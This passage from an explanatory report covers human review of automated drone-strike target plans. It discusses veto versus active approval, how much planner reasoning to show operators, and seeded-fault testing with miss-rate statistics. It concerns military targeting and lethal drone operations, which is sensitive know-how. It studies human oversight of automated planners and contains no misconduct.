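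The report's summary also mentions a drawback of the veto version, that it led to more strikes on "friendly" targets, meaning targets that a message had removed from the orders partway through the session. There were eight such strikes. Users of the veto version made more than users of either of the two middle versions, but people who ordered every strike themselves from the table made the most. The differences were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878).

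These numbers are too small to show whether a veto is more or less safe than active approval. Each participant had about five chances to strike a removed target, or 15 for each version. Participants made this mistake roughly one time in eight, although each message appeared in red with a sound. Mitchell and colleagues think the veto users had become complacent about firing, while those with the table had settled into an automatic routine of scanning the screen.

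Software could prevent this kind of mistake. A program that compares each target with the current orders just before launch would have blocked all eight strikes, provided someone had entered the change. A veto also gives less protection when many drones launch together, since an operator with 30 seconds to review 20 lines has 1.5 seconds for each.

The version with recommendations did worst, which surprised the researchers. Its users saw problems far ahead on the timeline and kept asking for delays to fix the whole schedule, while drones that needed immediate attention waited. The users often had no rule for when to stop. With a time budget, an operator stops comparing plans when the 40 seconds for that check run out and moves on to the next one.

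In both sessions, most of the drones' waiting time came from people not noticing that a drone needed them (63 per cent in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one). Operators could easily overlook held lines in the same way, so the software should remind them of any line still held after a set time.

The results of two overloaded participants give some support to partial approval. One lost track of a drone, gave up on its remaining targets and kept the other drones close to their plans. Another tried to manage all four drones and did badly with each, then improved dramatically after giving up on one. Two cases are weak evidence, but the second suggests that someone who can't review everything should drop part of the plan early.

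### How much of the planner's reasoning to show

Showing the operator why the planner chose a plan takes up screen space and reading time, so it should improve decisions enough to justify the space and time. US Army researchers tested such explanations in two experiments in which the planner offered two plans and recommended one.

In the first study, participants used uncrewed vehicles to defend a base in 24 scenarios (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*). The planner always recommended plan A over plan B. Participants also received messages, some of them relevant to the choice, about such things as patrols and the state of the vehicles. The messages supported plan A in 63 per cent of the scenarios and plan B in the rest. To reject a wrong recommendation, participants had to notice that the messages supported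 plan B.

Each participant worked through eight scenarios at each of three levels of explanation. The first showed only the basic plans. The second added the planner's reasoning about factors such as speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The third also marked the planner's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that people accepted correct recommendations 76 per cent of the time with the basic plans, 87 per cent with reasoning, and 89 per cent with reasoning and uncertainty. The last two rates did not differ significantly.

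Acceptance rates alone can mislead, because someone who approves everything accepts every good plan. According to Barnes and colleagues, people also accepted fewer wrong recommendations at the two higher levels, though their summary gives no rate for this. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, rather than just making them more willing to agree. It did not slow them down or add to their workload.

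The second experiment, reported in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), compared showing reasoning alone, reasoning with predicted outcomes, and both with uncertainty added. Correct acceptance was lowest with reasoning alone and highest with all three. Barnes and colleagues report that correct rejection followed the same trend and improved more. Bhaskara points out that an early account of the experiment gave no statistical tests for the acceptance rates, so their ranking is less certain than it sounds.

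Showing uncertainty may have helped with rejections because the display stated what the planner had assumed where it lacked information. In one scenario, the planner had no data on how long a search for a man would take and assumed that the vehicles would find him quickly. An operator can compare a stated assumption like that with the latest messages. For a target-assignment plan, the equivalent would be a line such as "assumes clear sky over all targets".

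More information can also do harm. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked people to supervise a convoy of three vehicles while software suggested route changes. In their first experiment, people who saw the software's reasoning (for example, dense fog ahead) were less likely to accept bad suggestions. When the display added information that people weren't sure how to interpret, they became more complacent again and performed worse.

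The added information was the age of the report behind the suggestion, such as one hour. This complicates matters, because similar information, a date beside each target, might have helped at Minab. The difference may be that the convoy's supervisors could not tell whether fog reported an hour ago still mattered. A date is probably safer with a rule, such as requiring the operator to hold any strike on a target that nobody has confirmed in the past 30 days.

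In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave people information about the alternative route as well as the current one. Explaining the software's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The researchers concluded that knowing more about the situation may reduce the harm from a confusing explanation. In a target-assignment plan, showing the bridge next to the depot may be more important than explaining at length why the planner chose the depot.

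Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose how much to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. A fixed display is also more practical for testing the review, because every participant sees the same thing.

### Testing the review with seeded faults

The experiments suggest how to design a review, but a unit can't learn from them how many bad plans its own operators would approve. To find out, the unit can have testers put deliberate errors, called seeded faults, into some sound plans. Operators then review these plans mixed with unchanged ones, without knowing which are which.

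Each fault should have a check that ought to catch it.

| Seeded fault | What should catch it |
|---|---|
| A hospital joins the no-strike list after the planner copied the list | Feasibility checker |
| A success probability changes from 0.1 to 0.8 | Comparison with the previous table |
| Two drones change places, so the plan scores 20 per cent worse | Second solver or bound |
| The top target has no drone | Operator, reading the plan by target |
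| New images show a playground at a supposed barracks | Operator |
| Infrared drones go to targets under cloud | Operator |

The testers then count the faulty plans that operators approved and the sound plans they rejected. An operator can easily lower either count by raising the other. For example, an operator who rejects every plan approves no faulty ones but rejects all the sound ones. Operators should also have to name the fault, because an operator who rejects a faulty plan for the wrong reason is right only by luck.

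A clean result means less than people tend to assume. If operators miss a fault with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in 60 trials is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence comes from

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

A review that catches all 60 faults in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 5 per cent. One miss in the 60 would raise this limit to about 8 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a miss.

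All 60 trials also have to test the same kind of fault. If the testers spread them evenly over the six faults in the table, each fault gets only ten trials, and ten trials without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent. The trials are also not independent if six operators review the same ten plans, because a playground that is hard to see in one image will be hard for all six to see.

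Testers can avoid part of this problem by testing the software separately. A program can insert thousands of range errors into plans overnight and record which ones the feasibility checker finds. Operators can then spend their time on the faults that only a person can catch.

The rarity of faults in ordinary work is harder to imitate. People who know that half the plans in a test are faulty will check more carefully than people who haven't seen a bad plan for months. But if only 2 per cent of the test plans are faulty, operators have to review 3,000 plans to see 60 faulty ones, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. A unit might use a higher rate in formal tests, treat those results as optimistic, and slip an occasional faulty plan into routine exercises. Faulty plans should stay on a system that can't send orders to real drones.

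When faults are rare, a rejection is also less likely to be correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans are faulty, and the operators catch 90 per cent of the faulty plans and accept 89 per cent of the sound ones, the best rate in the first two-plan experiment. They would correctly reject 18 plans and wrongly reject about 108. About six in seven rejections would be wrong, and a commander who noticed this might start to overrule the operators. Rejecting fewer sound plans therefore matters for safety as well as speed, and a test must include sound plans to measure how often operators reject them.

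The results apply only to the planner, display and time limit that the unit tested. If the operators had five minutes in the test and get one minute in an operation, the unit has to repeat the test with a one-minute limit.
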